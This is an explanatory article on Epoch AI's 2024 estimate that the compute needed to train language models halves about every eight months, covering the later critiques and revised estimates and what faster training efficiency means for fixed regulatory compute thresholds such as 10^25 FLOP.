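# Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress in language models and what it implies for compute thresholds

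## What did Epoch AI measure, and how fast did it find the required compute falling?

Algorithmic progress in language models is the fall over time in the computation developers need to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, worked with researchers at MIT to estimate its speed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation required had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

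Computation is measured here in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. For a language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. By this estimate, Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

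Researchers score a language model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of a text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute grows, following equations called scaling laws. Regulators are interested in training compute mainly because lower loss tends to come with greater capability, though the link is loose.

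A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule, such as a duty to notify a regulator, applies to a model or its developer. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, developers can eventually train dangerous models using less compute than a fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the threshold then has to be lowered.

The method came from work on image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained image classifiers from successive years and found that matching AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which means the required compute halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that such a figure can vary about tenfold depending on the target performance level. They instead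 fitted one statistical model to many classifiers at once and estimated a halving time of nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months).

### The data

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical approach to text. They collected data on more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 published papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. They measured performance by perplexity on three old benchmarks: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which contain Wikipedia articles and share a test set, and Penn Treebank, which contains newspaper text. These benchmarks are useful because researchers kept reporting results on them for a decade, so a recurrent network from 2012 can be compared with a GPT-style model from 2022.

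About 231 of the models had a known perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training set size, all of which the analysis needed. The main analysis keeps at most three models from any one paper, which removes roughly 50 more, because including several near-identical models from one team would make the result look more certain than it is. The dataset also leaves out models trained on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), models that look up text while predicting, and compressed models, because these probably scale differently.

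Most of these models are small by current standards. Of those whose training compute Ho and colleagues knew, about 80% used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a thousand times the top of that range. Because the estimate describes prediction error on Wikipedia and newspaper text, mostly for models far below that threshold, it doesn't show whether the compute needed for dangerous capabilities is falling at the same pace.

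### From a scaling law to a halving time

The starting point is the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 along with Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. In the original fit, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces, α was about 0.34 and β about 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore shrinks the middle term by about 21%, and doubling the data shrinks the last by about 18%.

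Nothing in this equation depends on the date. Ho and colleagues brought time in by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially:

N_eff = N × exp(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × exp(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates estimated by fitting. A newer model then counts as an older one with more parameters and more data. If g_D were 0.69 and g_N were zero, a 2021 model trained on one billion tokens would match a 2020 model of the same size trained on two billion.

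The halving time follows in a few lines. Effective parameters double once exp(g_N × T_N) equals 2, so their doubling time T_N is ln 2 / g_N, and in the same way T_D is ln 2 / g_D. Compute is proportional to N times D, and when two quantities multiply, their growth rates add: g_C = g_N + g_D. Dividing ln 2 by that sum gives

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since the reference year, and T_C is its doubling time. T_C is also the halving time of the physical compute needed to reach a fixed loss. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, then 1/T_C = 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8, so the required compute would halve every 8 months.

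Ho and colleagues modeled parameters and data as separate terms. They also tried an equation with a single compute term, but it gave halving times of one to five months and predicted unseen models poorly. It also implies, absurdly, that a network with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens is equivalent to one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

The equation makes strong assumptions: that efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate, that it grows by the same factor for small and large training runs, and that every developer has the same efficiency at a given date. Ho later called the last assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

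### Choosing among 90 specifications

Such an equation can reasonably be written in many ways, which give different estimates. Ho and colleagues compared 90 specifications, combining 15 structures with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps coefficients small to prevent overfitting). Some structures let progress act only on parameters or only on data. Some gave each benchmark its own coefficients, and some let progress change the exponents α and β instead of the effective quantities.

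Epoch AI compared specifications using leave-one-out cross-validation. It fitted the equation to every language model except one, predicted the missing model's loss, repeated this for each model in turn and averaged the squared errors. The preferred specification, "model 7", has separate values of A and B for each benchmark but common exponents and common rates of progress. It omits E, which the data were too noisy to estimate reliably. It explained about 91% of the variance in the held-out results. Another specification had a slightly smaller error, about 0.042 against 0.048, but it needed two more parameters and produced a different rate of progress for each benchmark instead of a single overall rate.

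Equations with no algorithmic progress did clearly worse, with errors of about 0.057 to 0.065, which is decent evidence that progress happened. Its speed is harder to establish, because equations with very different halving times predicted the held-out models almost equally well.

Oddly, nearly all the estimated progress in the preferred specification is in the data term. The yearly gain for parameters is close to zero, while the coefficients for data imply that data efficiency doubles about every six and a half months. Neither gain is statistically significant on its own. When one is higher in a resampled dataset, the other is lower, and only their combined effect on compute is reasonably stable.

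### The results, version by version

The numbers changed between the March 2024 preprint and the version published later that year in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The change isn't visible in the abstracts, which both give "approximately" eight months.

| Version | Preferred specification | Across specifications | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, March 2024 | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5 to 17.6) | about 8 months (95% interval about 5 to 14) |
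| NeurIPS 2024 | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) | 7.5 months (90% interval 1.7 to 22.5) | about 8 months (90% interval about 2 to 22) |

Ho and colleagues attribute the revision to correcting errors in the data and changing how they pooled the specifications. The preprint pooled the ten specifications that performed best in cross-validation, whereas the NeurIPS version pools the best variant of each structure, which better reflects how much the structures disagree. The intervals in the table are not directly comparable because the later version mostly reports 90% intervals. At 95%, the newer interval for the preferred specification is 2.4 to 14.8 months, so the revision mainly extended the interval toward faster progress.

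The NeurIPS version contains two errors. One chart swaps the medians, showing 6.1 months for the pooled estimate and 7.5 for the preferred specification; the text and appendices give them correctly. The body of the paper also once labels the interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months as 95%, although the abstract and an appendix treat it as 90%.

The most commonly quoted range, "5 to 14 months", is the older interval. It comes from the preprint's preferred specification, and Epoch AI still gives it in its web summary of the paper. This range leaves out the uncertainty about which equation is right, which is most of the uncertainty.

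A halving time of eight months means that the required compute falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. At the ends of the published interval, 22 and 2 months, the factors are about 1.5 and 64. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast end, but a regulator who took the interval at face value could not tell whether the compute needed to match a model at the threshold would fall by about a third in a year or by about 98%.

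### How sturdy is the estimate?

Most of the robustness checks in the appendices give estimates a little below the preferred figure of 6.1 months. Putting E back into the equation gives 5.4 months, and allowing for differences in how models split text into tokens gives 5.5. Modelling the similarity of systems from the same paper directly, instead of capping their number, gives 4.5. Around 13% of the models had the benchmark's test text in their training data, and a fit restricted to models whose data included the benchmark's training text but not its test text gives 5.7 months.

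The definition of training data matters more. Ho and colleagues count the size of the dataset, however many times the model passes over it. If they count every token the model sees, including repeats, the median drops to 3.0 months. If they also assume a single pass wherever a paper does not report the number of passes, it drops to 1.7 months, and the interval becomes so wide that the result is compatible with no progress. Their preference for dataset size is reasonable, because repeated passes bring diminishing returns and some papers report between 100 and 1,000 of them. But this choice by the analysts changes the median by a factor of two or more.

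Another check, which needs no scaling law, compares the compute used by a reference model with that used by later models of about the same perplexity. Against Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, this gives a halving time of 11.7 months, or a factor of about 2.0 per year. Against ALiBi, a later transformer variant, it gives 16.6 months, or about 1.7 per year. Ho and colleagues point out that both figures fall inside their pooled interval, but both lie outside the 90% interval of the preferred specification. The check uses only a handful of models and depends on the choice of reference model, a problem Erdil and Besiroglu had warned about with image classifiers, so it cannot overturn the main estimate. It does suggest that the slower half of the pooled interval should be taken seriously.

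The data provide little evidence on whether progress sped up during the period. Splitting the sample at the start of 2017 shows much faster progress afterwards, but splitting it at other years shows only a slight difference, and the test has little statistical power.

### The 22,000-fold gain, and the share due to scaling

If the required compute halved every seven and a half months, it fell by a factor of about 22,000 over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. By that estimate, algorithmic progress improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold.

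Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. No later model in their data matches an earlier one with 22,000 times less compute, or even 10,000 times less, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model large enough to make such a reduction possible. More seriously, the value of an innovation can depend on the size of the training run. Some techniques that help small models stop helping large ones, and some recent innovations do little or nothing at small scale. Older recurrent networks, for example, can be more efficient there than the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The paper therefore offers no compelling evidence that someone could now train a very small model to match a much larger one by applying every modern technique. This reservation is important for thresholds because projecting a legal limit ten years ahead means compounding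 the rate in the same way.

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the only architecture whose contribution Ho and colleagues estimated from their main dataset. They added a term to their model that lets transformers have a proportionally lower loss than other architectures with the same parameters and data. They then calculated how many times more compute an older architecture would need to match the transformer, a factor called the compute-equivalent gain. The median is 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and 8.4 for one of 10^22 FLOP. A gain of 9.6 is about 23% of the whole 22,000-fold improvement on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of average progress. The preprint had put the gain at 7.2. In a separate calculation, the gain from Chinchilla's recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data was small but clearly depended on scale: it was a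 factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022.

Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the performance gains to larger models and datasets, and only 5 to 40% to better algorithms. The credit each factor gets depends on the order in which the factors are added, so they used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order. Algorithms account for about 24% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, but only about 7% of the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3. These shares are low because spending on compute rose even faster than efficiency did, not because the compute requirement falls slowly, and the efficiency gain affects a fixed compute threshold however small its share of the improvement.

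### What the authors say the estimate cannot do

The data are noisy. Developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically, even with more data. Evaluation practices also differed. In the preferred specification, one year of progress reduces perplexity by around 10%, and Ho and colleagues argue that year-to-year changes in evaluation are too small to explain that reduction.

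The method also cannot separate better algorithms from better training data, because both reduce the number of tokens needed to reach the same loss. In an example from the paper's appendix, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut the WikiText perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter reimplementation of GPT-3 from 8.27 to 5.59. At 10% a year, that is more than three years of measured progress from a change in the data alone. This is an extreme case, because WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. Since the measurement includes gains from better data, "algorithmic progress" is a somewhat misleading name for it, though the distinction hardly matters for a threshold as long as good data are as easy to obtain as good algorithms.

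Finally, the eight-month estimate covers only pre-training, the first, general phase of training on large amounts of text. It excludes post-training, the later phase that shapes a model's behaviour and reasoning, and techniques such as prompting a model to reason step by step. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

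## How well has the estimate held up?

Researchers still use the 2024 estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model from October 2026, takes its pre-training rate from the preprint's halving time of 8.4 months. *The Closing Window* gives a much wider range, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Since 2025, a statistical critique and several experiments have suggested that the original figure is too high, at least for small training runs, but studies of newer models and harder benchmarks suggest that it is too low.

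### Do better algorithms change how much compute developers use?

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) dropped the 2024 equation's assumption that all developers are equally efficient at a given date. Whitfill asked what happens if developers choose the size of a training run after seeing how good their algorithms are.

If developers with better algorithms also use larger datasets, loss falls as datasets grow, partly because of the extra data and partly because of the better algorithms, which the equation does not measure. The fit attributes the whole fall to data and so understates progress over time. If those developers use smaller datasets instead, the fit understates the benefit of data and overstates progress.

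Either pattern is plausible. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company with much better algorithms can release the leading model after training on a modest dataset, and then has little reason to pay for a larger one. Developers do seem to differ in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

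Whitfill's evidence that the 2024 estimate is too fast comes from β, the scaling law's exponent for data. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed are free of this bias, and they give a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement in the data term divided by β, so a β nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too large. Correcting it would lengthen the halving time from eight months to about six years and reduce the yearly factor from 2.8 to about 1.1.

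Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed their low value to the scale of the models in their data. The experimental value is also uncertain, and the original Chinchilla fit of 0.28 would make the overstatement sevenfold. Whitfill also simulated the bias with the real dataset sizes and dates, setting the true growth rate at 45% a year. The fit estimated growth of 93% a year when the correlation between dataset size and hidden algorithmic quality was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much developers differ. Still, a fairly strong correlation produced only a twofold overstatement, so it is doubtful that selection explains the whole ninefold gap.

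Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, has accepted the criticism and called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an Epoch AI newsletter. The criticism applies to almost any estimate based on models that developers happened to train. One remedy is to run experiments in which researchers choose both the algorithm and the compute.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and have since revised their figures. They began with ablations, replacing parts of a small modern transformer with older equivalents and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, positional encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, and most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements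 together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (the main type of recurrent network before it), gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Published estimates for three further improvements are 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is about 290 times as large.

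Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

C is training compute, and 1.9 is their value for E, the irreducible loss. The exponent α was about 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer without the main improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at any size.

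The other scale-dependent change was Chinchilla's recipe, which replaced a 2020 recipe by Kaplan and colleagues that spent too much compute on parameters and too little on data. The two recipes perform similarly at the small scales Kaplan's team tested, but Chinchilla's performs better at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published scaling law and assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's recipe.

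They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets. At that size, moving from LSTMs to Kaplan-style transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, or about 3,360-fold in total. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the total is about 2.1-fold a year. But the 22,000-fold figure covers only the nine years from 2014. If both totals are spread over nine years, they come to about 2.5-fold and 3.0-fold a year, so the estimates differ by less than their headline rates do.

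The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so small errors in the exponents greatly change the extrapolated total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the 2024 figure. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, since few researchers have tried to scale them. The experiments give good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute over the range tested, but 3,360-fold is only a rough guess.

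### Progress compared with what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older algorithm is the reference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online critique revised in February 2026, gives an example. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 models and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025 models. If a developer switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing but the amount of compute, the 2024 method would record a further tenfold algorithmic gain by 2025.

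Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained on growing amounts of compute. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but they have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. A fast historical rate measured against an old baseline therefore doesn't guarantee any compute saving over current models.

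The gain from better algorithms also depends on how much compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues put the total algorithmic gain at 10^16 FLOP at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over a decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them, and capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing.

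### How much came from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of training data. Separate experiments, published in September 2026, compared the contribution of better data with that of better models. The researchers chose a representative public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models from scratch on combinations of the two with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the text collections from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Because losses on different collections are not comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

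At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. This is well below the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give, much as in Gundlach's ablations.

The experimenters expect these figures to miss gains that appear only in larger models or with longer texts. Many innovations in model design kept large training runs stable or made them fit into memory, so they made more compute usable without saving any at small scale. The experiments also left out synthetic data, text written by experts and better tokenisers. However, data filtering could matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for poor text. The result is good evidence that data contributed much of the efficiency gain in small models, but the total gain at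 the frontier could be larger or smaller.

A comparison of two real models, nanochat and GPT-2, gives a similar rate. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly breaks this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Together, the better algorithms and data would reduce the compute needed 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

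### Faster estimates from capability benchmarks

To measure capability instead of text prediction, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They fitted a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on the same scale, which allowed them to compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related capability to training compute:

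capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute with a fixed training recipe, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimates of k from families of models that share a recipe average 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Estimating k within families removes much of the bias that Whitfill described, because models in one family have the same algorithms. But only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models each. The Llama 2 models gave an estimate of 4-fold progress a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20-fold, and the confidence intervals together run from 1-fold to 50-fold. Estimating k from all models with known compute gave 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold, depending on which models count as the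 frontier, but this method probably counts some algorithmic gains as gains from compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave about 20-fold. Like the 2024 estimate, all these estimates assume that gains are the same at every scale.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) found still faster progress among models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that an earlier model already had. This differs from frontier progress, which is the gain in the best models' capabilities that better algorithms would bring for a given amount of compute.

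Scher measured capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of several capability levels, Scher identified the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. The median line implied that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. An average weighted by how reliable Scher judged each level to be gave a reduction of about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

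Individual lines are based on a handful of models, and their slopes ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A single inefficiently trained model can distort a line. Ho, Denain and colleagues cite GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that would be a 5^12-fold improvement a year, or more than 200 million-fold. Critics suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both widely regarded as inefficient, were responsible for Scher's result. Without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold.

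Distillation can make catch-up progress look especially fast, because compute estimates usually count the training of the new model but not of the stronger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, whereas Scher included them because developers will use existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice is better for predicting how soon others can reproduce a capability, but less useful for estimating what a developer could do without access to a stronger model. When Ho, Denain and colleagues included distilled models, their estimate fell slightly, from 6-fold to 5-fold, but this is a weak test of distillation's effect because developers often don't disclose it.

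Post-training also complicates the comparison, because benchmark scores reflect its benefits while the compute figures mostly cover only pre-training. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training in most of these models, though some, such as Grok 4, used far more. Reasoning models also use extra compute whenever they answer a question, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used when the model runs.

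Finally, developers may train newer models for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, and some test questions end up in training data. The Intelligence Index gives weight to using software tools, which few developers were training models to do in 2023. These effects exaggerate progress in general capability, though by how much is unclear.

Developers can catch up quickly even when shared algorithms improve slowly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that improvements shared across developers raised compute efficiency only 7.5-fold over its sample period. The compute needed to reach modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold over the same period, because the most efficient models also used techniques specific to their developer or to the model.

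### Ho's revised guess

In February 2026 Ho reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI and raised his own best guess, which includes post-training, to about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy", but doubted it was a coincidence that different methods all gave gains of several-fold a year. He also compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025 that used about the same training compute and does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies gains of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

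Ho also gave a reason to doubt his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so 10-fold annual progress would make the later model about a million times more efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that. He thinks better data and gains that depend on scale both contribute, but he isn't sure they add up to a factor of a million. His figure is best read as an informed judgement with a very wide interval.

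| Estimate | Period | Measure | Method | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Perplexity on old text benchmarks | Statistical fit | About 2.8 (1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill's first-pass correction | 2012–2023 | Same | Same fit, growth rate divided by nine | About 1.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on web text | Small experiments extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 2.1 |
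| Experiments on data and model recipes (2026) | 2019–2025 | Ten fairly easy benchmarks | Training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models up to 2025 | Capability score from 38 benchmarks | Statistical fit | About 6 (1 to 50) |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Lines through the most efficient models | 16 to 60 |
| Ho's revised guess | As of February 2026 | General capability, including post-training | Judgement | About 10 (2 to 50) |

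The first three rows are the most comparable because all concern pre-training loss over the same period, though the 2.1-fold rate is specific to an LSTM baseline and to 2023 budgets. Scher and Ho, Denain and colleagues both measure capability on recent benchmarks, but they treat distilled models differently and follow different sets of models. The 1.57-fold rate comes from small models and easy tests, so it does not contradict the faster rates for larger models. The rise from 2.8-fold to 16-fold or more does not show that progress sped up after 2023, because the measure changed along with the period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but this is a rate of capability growth, not of training efficiency.

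## What happens to a fixed threshold as training becomes more efficient?

Suppose that a model needs 10^25 FLOP of training to gain some dangerous capability, and that a law sets its threshold at that level. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the need after t years is

C(t) = 10^25 / r^t

The compute needed to reach that capability falls tenfold every 1 / log₁₀(r) years, where r is the factor by which it falls each year. A threshold meant to keep covering models with that capability has to fall at the same rate. The table applies the formula to four estimated rates and to both ends of the 90% interval that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published at NeurIPS.

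| Annual factor r | Source of the rate | Fall after three years | FLOP needed after three years | Time to a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Slow end of the NeurIPS interval | 3.4-fold | 3.0 × 10^24 | 5.7 years |
| 1.57 | Experiments on data and model recipes | 3.9-fold | 2.6 × 10^24 | 5.1 years |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues | 9.3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 years |
| 3 | Central 2024 estimate, rounded up | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
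| 10 | Ho's revised guess | 1,000-fold | 10^22 | 1 year |
| 64 | Fast end of the NeurIPS interval | 262,144-fold | 3.8 × 10^19 | 7 months |

The width of the interval matters more here than the central estimate. At the slow end, training the model three years later would still take about 300 A100 processors running at full speed for a year, while at the fast end one A100 could do it in a day and a half.

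Even without these extremes, errors in the assumed rate compound quickly. If a regulator lowers the threshold threefold a year and the true rate is tenfold, the threshold is 37 times too high after three years. If the true rate is 1.57-fold, the threshold is seven times too low, and the rule covers many models that lack the capability. After one year, the threshold would be only 3.3 times too high or 1.9 times too low, so a schedule does less damage if the regulator can correct it often.

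### More developers reach a capability while the leaders move on

Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so the leaders advance too. They adapted the idea from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe applied it to training data.

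In their model, hardware turns money into operations and algorithms turn operations into performance. Only the algorithms affect how many FLOP a capability needs, but both affect who can pay for it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If r is 3, three years of progress cut the FLOP needed 27-fold and the cost about 89-fold. A $50 million training run would then cost about $560,000.

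Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three groups of developers whose budgets stay constant. Suppose the budgets are 10^25, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, and r is 3. The largest developer has the capability from the start, the middle one gains it after 2.1 years and the smallest after 6.3. By the time the middle developer gains it, the largest can do with 10^25 FLOP what would have taken 10^26 at the start, so it will probably be the first to encounter any new danger.

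The example assumes that everyone has the same algorithms and uses only models they trained themselves. In practice, leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. Releasing a model's parameters closes the gap immediately for that model, because anyone who downloads them can use it without any training compute.

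A threshold can therefore serve two purposes that require it to move in opposite directions. To keep covering models with a given dangerous capability, it should fall by a factor of r each year. To cover only the leading models, it should rise with the physical compute used to train them, which Epoch AI estimates has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). After three years, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would be 3.7 × 10^23 for the first purpose if r is 3, and 1.25 × 10^27 for the second, about 3,400 times higher. A threshold left at 10^25 misses efficient models that have the original capability and covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier.

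The 5-fold growth may not last. Part of it comes from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach about nine months around 2027, at which point making them longer stops being worthwhile. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so the largest runs cannot keep growing 5-fold a year indefinitely.

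Raising the threshold also makes sense only if extra compute keeps giving the leaders a real advantage. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that returns to compute diminish, so "meek" models trained on modest budgets will eventually approach the best ones. A threshold that followed the largest training runs would then exempt models almost as capable as those it covered. Pilz and colleagues accept that weaker models catch up where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, which software could do with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. It is less clear that developers will soon reach a ceiling in the capabilities regulators worry about.

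A fixed capability can also become less dangerous over time, because leading developers could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before people can exploit them with weaker models. Where defence works, the threshold need not fall as fast as the formula implies. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour the attacker, since even a very capable protein model may not make it easy to find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

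### How many models will cross a fixed threshold?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. They assumed that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40% of it goes into training released models. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the cumulative totals, with 90% intervals.

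| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

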